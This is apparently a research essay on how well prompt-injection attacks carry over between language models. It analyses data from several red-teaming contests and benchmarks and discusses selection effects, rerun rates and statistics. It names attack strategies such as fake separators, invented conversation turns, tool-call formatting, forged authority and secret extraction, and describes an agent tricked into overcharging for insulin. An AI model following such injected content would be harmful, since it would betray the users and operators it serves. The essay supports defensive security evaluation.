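Any strategies that exploit features of particular models should also transfer less well. When the organisers replayed the stored attacks, the three best strategies (fake separators, invented turns of conversation, and text formatted as a tool call) succeeded about 30% of the time. Imitated reasoning, which had the highest ASR in the contest, succeeded 27% of the time. The organisers suggest that reasoning formats may differ between models, so an imitation of one model's format works less well on another. A difference of three points is too small to establish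 this. Most of the stored attacks also come from weaker models, and a strategy that contestants used mainly against those models would transfer worse for that reason alone.

Some attacks seem specific to one model, such as the 95 published attacks on Qwen that worked on no closed model. Two of the closed models, Nova 1 Premier and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were nearly as vulnerable as Qwen in the replays, so weak attacks are not an obvious explanation. But the organisers picked these attacks because they had failed elsewhere, and had tried each one only once per model.

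*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) provides clearer evidence. It comes from the team behind the Lambda contest, but language models wrote all the attacks in this experiment. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked all three models in 21 scenarios, with up to 15 tries per battle. Attackers won 7.9% of battles against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini.

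Opus and Gemini had opposite weaknesses in two scenarios. In one, the agent had to keep a secret, such as a password, and Opus, the most resistant model overall, did worst. In a repeat with 60 battles per model, it leaked the secret in 30, compared with 6 for GPT-5.4 and 3 for Gemini. In the other scenario, the agent had to decide whether to accept a research paper, and the attacker could forge an authoritative correction to the reviewers' scores. Attacks succeeded in 26 of 60 battles against Gemini, one against GPT-5.4 and none against Opus. Jain and colleagues chose these scenarios because the first results had shown large gaps. Choosing them this way tends to exaggerate differences, but the gaps persisted in this repeat and a later one.

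The same defence also affected the two weaknesses differently. The researchers added an instruction for the agent to trust its main task over later additions that contradict it. In two scenarios that relied on false authority, successful attacks fell from 23 in 90 battles to none. In the scenario with the secret, they stayed at 18 in 45.

That is hard to reconcile with a single general weakness behind all successful injections. Many models could still share narrower weaknesses, such as excessive trust in claims of authority, that are much stronger in some models than in others. Because the experiment included only one model per developer, it can't show whether the differences apply to whole model families or just to these three models.

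## How much of the measured transfer comes from the way the data were gathered?

Gray Swan designed its contests to collect working attacks, and the transfer rates are a by-product. Contestants chose which models to attack, how long to keep trying and which texts to reuse on other models. The organisers then replayed a sample of the winning attacks once each. Some of these choices raise the measured transfer rates and others lower them.

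### Why 100% is the wrong yardstick

A transfer rate of 50% may not mean that half of the attacks were specific to the source model, because many attacks also fail when repeated on the source model itself. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the full paper on the IPI Arena, reports that at least 50% of winning attacks on the Claude and GPT models succeeded again when rerun, a rate similar to that of weaker models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Up to half of the winning attacks on a model therefore failed on a second try.

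Luck explains much of why winning texts fail when they are rerun on the same model. Suppose contestants try 1,000 texts once each on a model. Twenty of the texts work half the time, and the other 980 work 1% of the time. The contest would record about 20 wins, ten from each group. If those winning texts were rerun, about five from the first group and almost none from the second would win again, so the rerun rate would be about 26%.

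To put this generally, let p_A be the chance that a given text succeeds on model A in one try, and p_B the same for model B. If contestants try each text once, and the averages run over all the texts they try, then

rerun rate of A = average of (p_A × p_A) / average of p_A

transfer rate from A to B = average of (p_A × p_B) / average of p_A

If B is exactly as vulnerable as A to every text, the transfer rate to B equals A's rerun rate. Transfer is then complete, even if both rates are only 50%. The transfer rate can exceed the rerun rate, since an attack can succeed more reliably on a weaker target than on the source.

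Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on one other model 44% of the time. If the same attacks succeeded 50% of the time when rerun on Opus, that model was almost as vulnerable to them as Opus was. If the rerun rate was 80%, the model resisted nearly half of the attacks that reliably beat Opus. The organisers give only a lower limit of 50% for the rerun rate, so either case is possible. Zou's range of 15 to 50% for ART has the same problem, because he didn't give a rerun rate.

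Contestants beat Opus in about one of every 200 attempts, but the winning attacks succeeded again at least half the time when rerun. The stored attacks on Opus are therefore mostly texts with some real ability to beat it, unlike the invented example, where half are lucky tries.

The ART organisers replayed attacks with temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's replies are, at its minimum where a model allowed it. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures. The average success rate of a single try hardly changed except at the highest temperatures, but individual prompts' chances of success became much more varied as the temperature rose. At the lowest setting, a prompt tends to work nearly always or nearly never. An ART attack that won on an unlikely reply would therefore probably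 fail every replay, which lowers both the rerun and transfer rates.

### One replay per attack, and only 44 attacks on Opus

Replaying each attack once doesn't bias the average transfer rate, but it can't show how reliably each attack works. A transfer rate of 50% could mean that half of the attacks always work on the target, or that every attack works half the time. An attacker who can try each attack five times would succeed with half of them in the first case and about 97% in the second. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that one run per attack may give unreliable results, and say that repeated runs would be better.

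Small samples add to the uncertainty. Suppose 60% of the 44 attacks on Opus work on some target. The following is arithmetic, not a figure from the organisers. The Wilson formula, a standard one for proportions in small samples, gives the 95% interval

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

A 60% rate among 44 attacks has a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 73%. Among the 344 attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same rate would have an interval of about 55% to 65%.

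Even the interval of 45 to 73% is too narrow, because the formula treats the 44 attacks as independent. They come from at most 17 scenarios, or about three per scenario on average, and attacks on the same scenario probably succeed or fail together. If that correlation were 0.5, the 44 attacks would be equivalent to about 22 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 40 to 77%. The lowest and highest rates in the Opus row, 44% and 81%, probably reflect a real difference between targets, but most of the rates in between are too close together to rank the targets reliably. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites earlier warnings that small evaluations of language models yield wide intervals and unreliable comparisons.

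### Contestants carried attacks from model to model

More replays would reduce this kind of uncertainty, but they would not remove the problem of contestants reusing attacks.

Chouldechova and colleagues define a transfer attack as one built on a different system from the one under test. The contest data don't record where an attack was built, only which model it beat. A contestant might write an attack against Gemini, find that it works, and paste it into a conversation with Opus. If it works there too, the organisers may store it as an attack on Opus. When they replay it on Gemini, the result goes into the matrix as a transfer from Opus to Gemini, even though the attack was written against Gemini and had already worked there.

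The text does work on both models, so the transfer is real, but contestants selected the text for working on both. Suppose half the texts that can beat Opus always work on Gemini and the other half never do. Someone who develops attacks on Opus alone would see 50% of them transfer to Gemini. If contestants only tried texts on Opus that had already beaten Gemini, the matrix would show 100% transfer from Opus to Gemini.

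The organisers' removal of duplicates doesn't prevent this. They deleted a text only if it exactly matched another that had beaten the same model in the same scenario. The same text could therefore appear in the rows of several source models, and two texts that differed by a single character could both stay in the same row.

Dziemian and colleagues warn that contestants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others, which may inflate transfer, but they don't estimate by how much. Most models attracted between 130 and 160 contestants. If that held for all 13, the average contestant tried about four models, and the most active ones probably tried more. Each contestant saw a different set of anonymous model names, so they couldn't choose targets by reputation, but they could still paste the same text into a conversation with another model.

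The timing of successes also points to reuse. Successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro, SecAlign 70B (a model from Meta) and Qwen3 VL 235B rose faster somewhere between the 4,000th and 9,000th attempts on each model, and the organisers suggest that contestants had found effective strategies and were reapplying them. The competition added GPT-5.1 only for the last wave of scenarios, when contestants already had working methods. The 109 attacks stored for GPT-5.1 may therefore transfer well for the same reason as those credited to o3 in ART.

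The small number of universal templates doesn't show how common reuse was, because the organisers' search left out groups that covered fewer than three scenarios. The search therefore missed texts that were pasted from model to model within a single scenario. This is the kind of reuse that matters for the matrix, because the replays kept each attack in its own scenario. The organisers could measure it from their own data by removing from each cell every text that closely matches one that succeeded against the target model during the contest.

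Reuse can also raise the measured transfer from weak models to Opus. A contestant who beats Opus may then use the same text on Gemini, which adds an attack known to beat Opus to Gemini's row. These rates are still close to zero, so reuse cannot explain why they are low.

### A few people wrote most of the attacks

The 50 contestants who made about 88% of the attempts also produced about the same share of the successes, so they succeeded about as often per attempt as the other 414, who made only about 80 attempts each. They produced more winning attacks mainly because they tried more.

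Because of this concentration, the matrix describes the habits of a few dozen people. That doesn't push transfer rates up or down in an obvious way. But if three or four people wrote most of the 44 attacks on Opus, the Opus row shows how well their methods carry over, and another group might have found attacks that transfer more or less widely. Dziemian and colleagues don't break down the rows by author, so the effect on the Opus row, where it would matter most, is unknown. The intervals above also leave out this source of error.

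### Mistakes by the judge can look like transfer

An attack that exploits an error in the judge may be scored as a success on every model. In one ART scenario, an attack counted only if the agent overcharged for insulin while knowing that this was wrong. A contestant persuaded the agent that the insulin was ten times as concentrated as usual, which made a price ten times higher seem fair. The agent made the sale but never acknowledged breaking a rule, so the attack shouldn't have counted. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives this as an example of a false success that the automated judges accepted.

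Mistakes like these matter most for robust models. Suppose that one attempt in 1,000 produces a false success on any model. In ART, these would make up about 7% of the successes against Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning, whose attack success rate was 1.47%, but only 1.5% of those against Llama 3.3 70B. Attacks that produce false successes don't depend on the model's weaknesses, so they would transfer almost everywhere and make attacks on robust models look more transferable than they are. The stricter judge that the organisers used to build the ART set should have removed many of these attacks. The IPI Arena is less prone to such mistakes because a program checked the agent's action in 39 of its 41 scenarios.

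### How much of the one-way pattern is automatic?

Only strong attacks beat a robust model, so the attacks in its row are strong by selection. Part of the one-way pattern in the matrix follows from this alone. Suppose that contestants try one pool of texts on both A and B. The texts that beat both models are the same whichever model comes first, so

transfer rate from A to B × ASR of A = transfer rate from B to A × ASR of B

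The ASRs of Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro were 0.5% and 8.5%. If both models were tested on the same pool of texts, successful attacks on Opus would therefore transfer to Gemini 17 times as often as successful attacks on Gemini would transfer to Opus, whatever the two models' weaknesses are. This would be true even if the models failed independently, because each transfer rate would then equal the target's ASR, 8.5% for Gemini and 0.5% for Opus.

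The direction of the pattern is therefore weak evidence that models share weaknesses, but the size of the transfer rates is much better evidence. If models failed independently, attacks that worked on Opus would succeed against any other model at most 8.5% of the time, because no model in the contest had a higher ASR than that. They succeeded at least 44% of the time, more than five times as often. Reuse and judging errors could explain some of this gap, but they would have to be very common to explain all of it.

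Selection by effort has the opposite effect. Contestants had little reason to improve a text once it had beaten Gemini, so many of the attacks in Gemini's row were only just good enough to beat it. An attacker who practiced on Gemini but wanted to beat Opus would keep improving the text. The near-zero transfer rates from weak models to Opus show that the attacks contestants wrote for weak models seldom work on Opus, but they are poor evidence of what someone could develop on a weak model with Opus in mind.

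### What the fixed set was made of

The seven models outside the Claude and GPT families and Grok 4 supplied 1,888 of the 2,679 attacks in the IPI set, or 70%. Opus supplied 1.6%. Every score on the whole set therefore mainly measures how well attacks on weaker models transfer.

Even that small share of its own attacks affects the result for Opus. At least 22 of the roughly 67 successes against Opus were reruns of attacks that had first beaten it, so at least about a third of the successes are not evidence of transfer. That leaves at most about 45 successes from the 2,635 attacks that first beat other models, or 1.7%.

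Weighting the sources equally would change the score in a misleading direction. Opus would score at least 4.8%, based on the lower limits that the organisers reported for five sources (50% for Opus, 10% for Sonnet 4.5, and 1% each for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4), but about four-fifths of that would come from Opus's own attacks. A fairer comparison between models would drop each target's own attacks, then weight the remaining sources equally.

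The later set of 1,130 attacks was selected more strongly. Anthropic wrote in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that these attacks had shown "high transferability across target models". Scores on this set overstate how well a typical winning attack transfers, because the selection removed attacks that worked on only one or two models. The set is still useful for comparing new models, and it is a stricter test than a random sample of winning attacks. Anthropic also notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro's score isn't directly comparable with the others, because that model took part in the contest that supplied the attacks.

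### Thinking and filters were mostly off

The IPI organisers turned off extended reasoning, or thinking, for ten of the 13 models, leaving it on for Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. Attacks on Haiku succeeded against Opus less often than attacks on Sonnet did, although Haiku was nearly as robust as Sonnet. This difference may come partly from the thinking setting, because Haiku ran with thinking and Sonnet and Opus ran without it. The difference is therefore weaker evidence against an effect of the shared developer.

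The effect of thinking on resistance seems to depend on the model and the task. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8, an automated attacker's attempts in coding tasks succeeded 7.0% of the time with thinking and 17.4% without. In browser tasks, professional red-teamers' attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time with thinking and 17.8% without. Kimi K2, the only model the IPI organisers replayed in both modes, resisted somewhat better with thinking. Transfer rates between models without thinking therefore can't simply be adjusted up or down for models that use it.

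The effect of filters is easier to interpret. They were off in the contest, but commercial products often have them. In Anthropic's coding tests, probes that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it cut the success rate against Opus 4.8 with thinking from 7.0% to 2.1%. In the browser tests, a stronger combination of safeguards cut it from 31.5% to 0.08%. Anthropic was testing its own products, and in one computer-use test of Opus 5 the probes made no measurable difference. Still, these results suggest that the contests overstate how often an attack that works on one finished product also works on another.

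### What survives

Dziemian and colleagues argue that the differences in robustness reflect the models rather than uneven attention from attackers. Most models faced a similar number of contestants, and a model's ASR was not clearly related to how many it faced. The models' ranking also stayed largely stable as attempts accumulated, and every model except GPT-5.1 received enough attempts to pass the point where some models' success rates had jumped.

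These are good answers to doubts about the ranking of the models. Opus received about 12,000 attempts and Gemini 19,600, so equal numbers of contestants didn't mean equal effort, but the attack success rate already adjusts for the number of attempts. A gap between 0.5% and 8.5% is also unlikely to come from who happened to attack which model. But neither answer addresses transfer, because contestants could have reused attacks heavily on every model without changing the ranking.

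The best check on reuse comes from models that nobody could attack during the contest. Gemini 3 Pro was added only for the replays. Across the whole set, 16% of attacks succeeded against it, but apparently at least 44% of the attacks on Opus did, since the organisers give 44% as the lowest rate for those attacks on any other model. Contestants hadn't selected those attacks for working on Gemini 3 Pro, but some of the attacks may have worked on its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the check isn't perfect. The benchmark by Korgul and colleagues avoids this problem because every model faced the same prepared texts, and injections that beat its most resistant model still transferred widely.

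Attacks that beat a robust model carry over to models from other developers far more often than chance would predict. The 44 to 81% range is less certain. It could overestimate transfer for an attacker who practises only on Opus, because contestants may have brought attacks to Opus that already worked elsewhere, and underestimate it for an attacker who can try each text several times or doesn't care whether the agent hides what it did.

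The low rates in the opposite direction are reliable as a description of the attacks that contestants wrote, since including attacks they had already used on Opus could only have raised those rates. They are much less reliable as evidence of what an attacker could achieve by practising on a weak model, because the contest gave nobody a reason to try that.

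## Do other public contests show the same pattern?

Gray Swan ran both the ART challenge and the IPI Arena on one platform and chose which attacks to replay in similar ways, so a pattern that appears in both could come from its methods. Four contests run by other organisers between 2023 and 2025 provide a check. People wrote the attacks in all four, but the tasks and most of the models were different. The results confirm that injections can work on models their authors never attacked. They give much weaker support to the one-way pattern, in which attacks on robust models transfer widely but attacks on weak models don't.

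### HackAPrompt and Tensor Trust (2023)

HackAPrompt drew more than 2,800 participants in 2023. All the attacks were direct injections. Contestants typed text into ten prompt templates, such as one for a translation bot, and had to make the model output a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. They could choose OpenAI's GPT-3 or ChatGPT, or Google's open-weight FLAN-T5-XXL.

The organisers then sampled the prompts that had succeeded against each model and reran them on all three, as well as on Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) concludes that prompts generalised across models, "though not consistently".

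ChatGPT had been the harder target in tests before the contest, so the organisers doubled the score for beating it. Yet prompts that beat GPT-3 transferred better to FLAN-T5, Llama 2 and GPT-4 than prompts that beat ChatGPT, which is the opposite of what we would expect if attacks on robust models transfer best.

This is only weak evidence against the one-way pattern, because ChatGPT may not have been much more robust than the others. Contestants succeeded in 7% of practice attempts on both ChatGPT and GPT-3, and in 8% on FLAN-T5. The scoring also encouraged tricks that only suited ChatGPT. For example, ChatGPT tended to add unwanted text after the set phrase, and one team prevented this by making the prompt so long that the model had room for only a few more words. This trick relies on ChatGPT's length limit, so there is little reason to expect it to work on other models. Schulhoff and colleagues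 suggest two other explanations: GPT-3, FLAN-T5 and Llama 2 all work by continuing a text, and OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to resist attacks already known from ChatGPT.

The ChatGPT prompts also did poorly when rerun on ChatGPT itself, largely because OpenAI had updated the model since the contest. This makes their transfer rates hard to interpret, since the natural comparison for a transfer rate is the success rate on the original model. FLAN-T5 ran locally and hadn't changed, and the prompts written for it succeeded again about 90% of the time.

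Tensor Trust, an online game also from 2023, had players write defences as well as attacks. A defender wrote instructions that should make a model say "access granted" only when someone entered a secret code. An attacker tried either to get the phrase without the code (hijacking) or to make the model reveal the code (extraction). The paper *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) reports 126,808 attacks, all written by players against GPT-3.5 Turbo.

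To build a benchmark, the researchers paired successful attacks with other players' defences at random. They kept only the pairs in which the attack succeeded against at least two of three reference models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, Anthropic's Claude Instant 1.2 and Google's PaLM 2. This left 775 hijacking pairs and 569 extraction pairs. The table shows the results for the six models not used in the selection. The last column shows how often each model accepted the correct code in the hijacking test.

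| Target model | Hijacking succeeded | Extraction succeeded | Accepted the correct code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 16% | 31% | 82% |
| Claude 2.0 | 47% | 49% | 53% |
| Llama 2 7B | 34% | 55% | 19% |
| Llama 2 13B | 51% | 70% | 27% |
| Llama 2 70B | 50% | 82% | 45% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 59% | 67% | 64% |

Attacks written for an OpenAI model also worked on models from Anthropic and Meta. The rates overstate how often this happens, because an attack that beat only GPT-3.5 Turbo could not enter the benchmark. Llama 2 7B resisted two-thirds of the hijacking attempts, but it also rejected the correct code about 80% of the time, so it was often refusing to cooperate at all.

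GPT-4 was the most resistant model that still performed its task. Attacks on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded against it in 16% of hijacking pairs, well above the near-zero rates at which attacks on weak models succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in the IPI Arena. The filter explains some of that difference. Toyer and colleagues speculate, much as Schulhoff and colleagues do, that GPT-4 did well partly because it resists attacks that exploit GPT-3.5's known weaknesses. If so, having the same developer can reduce transfer from an older model to its successor, whereas the ART organisers thought it increased transfer between models.

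In a small test outside the game, the researchers adapted three promising attacks and tried them on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard, using ten phrasings of a request that the chatbots normally refused. One attack worked reliably on all three chatbots, while the other two did no better than irrelevant text. This was a jailbreak test, and three hand-picked attacks are too few to estimate a transfer rate.

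Tensor Trust players could also reuse attacks easily, because they could read every attack made on their own account. *What Victims Take Away* (2026), a later study of the game, reports that defenders could choose their model. Of the attacks on other players, 78% targeted GPT-3.5 Turbo, 13% Claude Instant and 8% PaLM 2. An attack recorded against Claude Instant may therefore be a copy of one that had already beaten GPT-3.5 Turbo, so transfer rates from these records would have the same problem as those from the IPI Arena.

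### LLMail-Inject: an email assistant with defences

LLMail-Inject (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), which Microsoft and its partners ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, is closer to the IPI Arena. Each of its 839 participants played an outsider who could only send an email to someone with an AI assistant. The email had to make the assistant send a message to a fixed address. The contest used two models, Microsoft's open-weight Phi-3-medium and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and combined each with various defences, such as a text classifier, a second language model acting as judge, or several defences at once. Fewer than 1% of submissions in the first phase succeeded from start to finish.

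GPT-4o-mini was harder to beat than Phi-3. On a leaderboard from the second phase, 23 teams had beaten Phi-3 on the first level when it was protected by the text classifier, compared with 6 for GPT-4o-mini. With all the defences in place, 3 teams had beaten Phi-3 and none had beaten GPT-4o-mini.

The two models also seemed to fail in different ways. Direct instructions worked on Phi-3, while attacks on GPT-4o-mini had to look like part of the assistant's task. This fits the IPI organisers' view that simple tricks work on weak models and fail on strong ones, but it is Abdelnabi and colleagues' qualitative impression of the attacks. The hardest setting to attack on GPT-4o-mini was the one with only two emails to summarise, while on Phi-3 it was the one in which the attacker had to steal a figure from another email. This difference is hard to explain if models differ only in overall robustness.

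After the contest, the organisers replayed attacks on four models that contestants had not faced. Success required only an unauthorised tool call.

| Target model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% |
| GPT-5 mini | 47% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 32% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 22.8% |

SecAlign's 32% is the most striking of these because Meta trained the model specifically to resist prompt injection, and attacks on it succeeded less than 5% of the time in earlier benchmarks. Those benchmarks mostly use a few fixed templates, so human-written attacks can transfer to a model that has learned to resist the standard ones. SecAlign is also the only target not made by OpenAI, so it provides the only evidence that attacks that first beat GPT-4o-mini transfer to another developer's model.

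The replays pool attacks on Phi-3 with attacks on GPT-4o-mini, so they don't show which transferred better. They do suggest that some attacks still work when the task changes. When the organisers presented GPT-4o as a coding agent and kept the attack texts unchanged, the success rate fell from 58% to 37%.

The contest data also roughly indicate how often people reuse attacks. Participants submitted 208,095 distinct prompts a total of 461,640 times, or 2.2 times each on average. Some repeats were second tries at the same level, but Abdelnabi and colleagues note that participants also tried the same prompt at different levels, which could mean a different model or defence. The researchers therefore preferred to compare levels by the share of teams that eventually solved each one.

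### Gandalf: Agent Breaker, where players could not choose their model

Lakera, a security company, collected attacks through a game called Gandalf: Agent Breaker, whose design limits this kind of reuse. Each of 947 players in a closed trial received one of seven models at random and kept it throughout, so a player could not beat one model and then paste the text into another. Players could still have shared texts outside the game. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. Players attacked ten simulated applications, including a travel planner and a code reviewer, with both direct and indirect injections.

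Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) report in *Breaking Agent Backbones* that 10,935 of 194,331 distinct attacks succeeded. They resubmitted every successful attack to all seven models and scored each result from 0 to 1 by how closely the output matched the attacker's goal. They then kept the seven attacks with the highest average scores for each combination of application and difficulty level, 210 in total.

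These 210 attacks average 0.56 across models and levels. The attacks that Lakera published, after removing the strongest, average only 0.18. If both averages cover the seven models in the game, the average score on the six models other than the source is

(7 × overall average − score on the source model) / 6

An attack cannot score more than 1 on its source model, so the 210 attacks must average at least 0.49 on the other six models. By the same calculation, the published attacks would average 0.04 on the other models if they always worked on their source, and 0.13 if they scored 0.5 there. Most of the successful attacks in this game therefore seem to have transferred poorly, while a few transferred very well.

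The 210 attacks are about 2% of the successful ones, and Bazinska and colleagues chose them because they did well on many models. These attacks show that widely transferable attacks exist, but not how likely a typical attack is to transfer. It's also unclear from the averages whether the best attacks came from players who faced the most resistant models. The same 210 attacks became a benchmark for 34 models, and model size had little effect on the scores. Kimi K2 Thinking, which no player had attacked, had an average score of 0.34 against them.

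### When programs write the attacks

In some contests, programs write the attacks. In the AgentBeats Security Arena, the source of Lambda's 1,433 winning attacks, 22 teams each built an attacking program and a defending one. The attacker could read the full history of a battle and revise its text after every round, while the defender handled each attempt with no record of earlier ones.

These attacks are weaker evidence about human-written ones, even though many of their methods worked in several scenarios. Every program used the same model, which rules out any test of transfer between models and means that this model wrote all the attack texts. Similarities between the texts may reflect that model's style as much as any weakness in the defenders. In Lambda's early test with three commercial models, the choice of attacker mattered as much as the choice of defender, so results from one attacking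 model may not hold for another, let alone for people.

People also bring knowledge from outside the contest. In Tensor Trust, for example, players learned that a certain rare word made GPT-3.5 Turbo behave strangely, a flaw already described online. Attacks using that word spread through the game within weeks, though they probably transferred badly because the flaw was specific to one model.

Human techniques can still transfer when a model writes the attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 extract 12 families of techniques from the successful attacks in the second phase of their contest and use them to write 500 new attacks. Without revision, 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2. A persistent attacker could do better by improving the attacks that failed.

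### Where the contests agree, and why their rates are not comparable

In each of the four human contests, as in Gray Swan's two, some attacks worked on models outside the contest and many failed. Newer models also tended to resist old attacks better than earlier models from the same developer. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 Turbo in Tensor Trust, GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o in LLMail-Inject, and Gemini 3 Pro did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro in the IPI replays.

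The rates themselves measure different things:

| Contest | What counted as success in the replay | Attacks replayed | Result on models outside the contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt | A set phrase or a hidden key | A sample of successful prompts | Uneven transfer |
| Tensor Trust | "Access granted" without the code | Pairs that beat two of three reference models | 16–59% (hijacking) |
| LLMail-Inject | An unauthorised tool call | Attacks from the contest | 23–58% |
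| Agent Breaker | A score from 0 to 1 | The 210 with the best average over seven models | 0.34 on Kimi K2 Thinking |

Success rates from different contests aren't directly comparable. Tensor Trust attacks succeeded 16% of the time on GPT-4, and LLMail-Inject attacks succeeded 23% of the time on GPT-5, but this doesn't mean that GPT-5 is easier to hijack. The Tensor Trust attacks came from players who faced GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the LLMail-Inject attacks came from contestants who faced newer models and often had to get past defences too. The IPI Arena's concealment rule also makes its rates incomparable with LLMail-Inject's.

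The evidence for the one-way pattern still comes mainly from Gray Swan's contests and from the benchmark by Korgul and colleagues. LLMail-Inject could provide an independent test. Its public data include the model, team and time of every submission, so anyone could take the attacks that first succeeded against Phi-3 and replay them on GPT-4o-mini, and vice versa, leaving out texts that a team had already tried on both.

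## Are larger or more capable models harder to hijack?

Newer models usually resist old attacks better than their predecessors, as GPT-5 did compared with GPT-4o in LLMail-Inject. This may be because newer models are more capable, because they are larger, or because their developers have learned how to train models against injection. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Its capability is how well it does on tests of knowledge or useful work. Size and capability often rise together, and both vary between developers, so their effects are hard to separate.

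In the Gray Swan contests, models of similar capability could differ greatly in robustness, so capability can't be the only cause. The organisers of both contests concluded that capability is a poor guide to robustness, but the contests included too few models to show that capability matters little.

### A science exam as a stand-in for capability

Both papers measure capability with GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts wrote to be hard to answer even with a search engine. GPQA is convenient because scores are available for most models, but it tests scientific knowledge and reasoning. A model can do well on it without being good at handling email or spotting a planted instruction.

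*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* compares each model's GPQA score with its average ASR in replays of stored attacks from the ART challenge. It reports a "non-negligible negative correlation", so models with higher GPQA scores tended to be less vulnerable. But it concludes that there is little or no consistent relation, mainly because of two pairs of OpenAI models.

o3-mini and o4-mini have similar capabilities but differ substantially in robustness. Attacks written for other models worked especially often on o3-mini. The comparison slightly favours o4-mini, which wasn't in the contest, because the stored set includes attacks chosen for having beaten o3-mini and none chosen for having beaten o4-mini. But the set holds at most 220 attacks from any one model (five for each of 44 scenarios) out of 4,700, so this can explain a gap of no more than about five percentage points.

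GPT-4.5 is about ten times as large as GPT-4o and does better on capability tests, but the organisers found that its robustness was not proportionally greater. This is a weak argument that larger models are no harder to hijack, since nobody should expect a tenfold increase in size to produce a proportional gain on any test. GPT-4.5 could still be somewhat more robust.

Exceptions like these don't rule out a real trend. The organisers also plotted ASR against release date and found little or no correlation, which suggests that the industry as a whole was not making steady progress against prompt injection by early 2025.

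### What a correlation from 13 models can rule out

Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's GPQA score with its ASR in the IPI Arena. They describe the correlation as weak (r = −0.31), and it is not statistically significant (p = 0.299). If capability and ASR were unrelated, 13 models would show a correlation at least this strong about 30% of the time.

A non-significant result from 13 models doesn't show that the true correlation is close to zero. The standard way to get a range for it is the Fisher transformation, which converts r to a quantity whose error is easier to calculate:

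z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

95% interval for z = z ± 1.96 / √(n − 3)

With r = −0.31 and n = 13, z is −0.32 and the margin is 0.62, so z lies between −0.94 and 0.30. Converting these limits back gives a correlation between about −0.74 and +0.29. A correlation of −0.74 would mean that differences in GPQA scores account for over half of the variation in ASR between models (0.74 squared is 0.55). A correlation of +0.29 would mean that more capable models are slightly easier to attack.

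With only 13 models, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.55 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were −0.5, which would be substantial, a study of this size would miss it about six times in ten.

There are other reasons to distrust the estimate. The formula treats the 13 models as independent, but they came from only nine developers, so the interval should probably be wider. Several of the best models also have nearly the same GPQA score, so the exam can't show whether the remaining differences in ability between them affect how easily they are hijacked.

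A single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, can also shift the result considerably. It scores about 85% on GPQA and had the highest ASR in the contest, 8.5%. That probably puts it well above the trend line at the capable end, and leaving it out would make the correlation more negative. SecAlign 70B was specially trained to resist injection, so its robustness is weak evidence about the effect of general ability.

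### Model size by itself

The effect of size is harder to study than that of capability, because most developers of closed models don't publish parameter counts. Open-weight families allow a cleaner comparison, and the Tensor Trust tests included Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The two larger models were easier to attack than the smallest, and attempts to extract the secret code succeeded more often at each larger size.

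The larger models also accepted the correct code more often, while the smallest often refused to cooperate. An injection is also an instruction, so greater size may make a model more vulnerable by making it more responsive, unless its developer also trains it to distinguish where instructions come from.

In the Agent Breaker benchmark, size had little effect across 34 models, which is better evidence than a comparison of two or three. But the models come from different developers, so the benchmark can't hold training constant. A developer that can afford to train a very large model can probably also afford more safety training, which would make size look more protective than it is.

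Many recent models have more than one measure of size. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters for each piece of text it processes. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters in total and uses 23.4 billion at a time. Anyone testing for an effect of size has to choose between the total and active counts, and the order of models can depend on that choice.

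The same report tests Beam and ten other open-weight models, three of them from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, on two sets of agent tasks, MirrorDojo and MirrorDyn, which Reflection adapted from existing benchmarks. On MirrorDojo, attacks succeeded 17.9% of the time against DeepSeek's V4 Flash, 0.9% against the heavier V4 Pro, and 0.0% against the later V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek evidently closed the gap between Flash and Pro without moving to its heavier model. The two most vulnerable models, Inkling 1T and GPT-OSS-120B, differ about eightfold in size, judging by their names.

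### When weak agents look safe

Reflection's tests have an advantage over the GPQA comparisons because they measure ability on the same tasks in which the attacks occur. In each attacked episode, the agent receives an ordinary task and reads content containing one fixed message that poses as the user. Reflection ran 949 such episodes per model on MirrorDojo. It also counted how many ordinary tasks each model completed without an attack, and repeated the attacks after adding a short policy to the agent's instructions.

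| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | ASR | ASR with the added policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 93.8% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 92.8% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 91.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Muse Glimmer | 89.7% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
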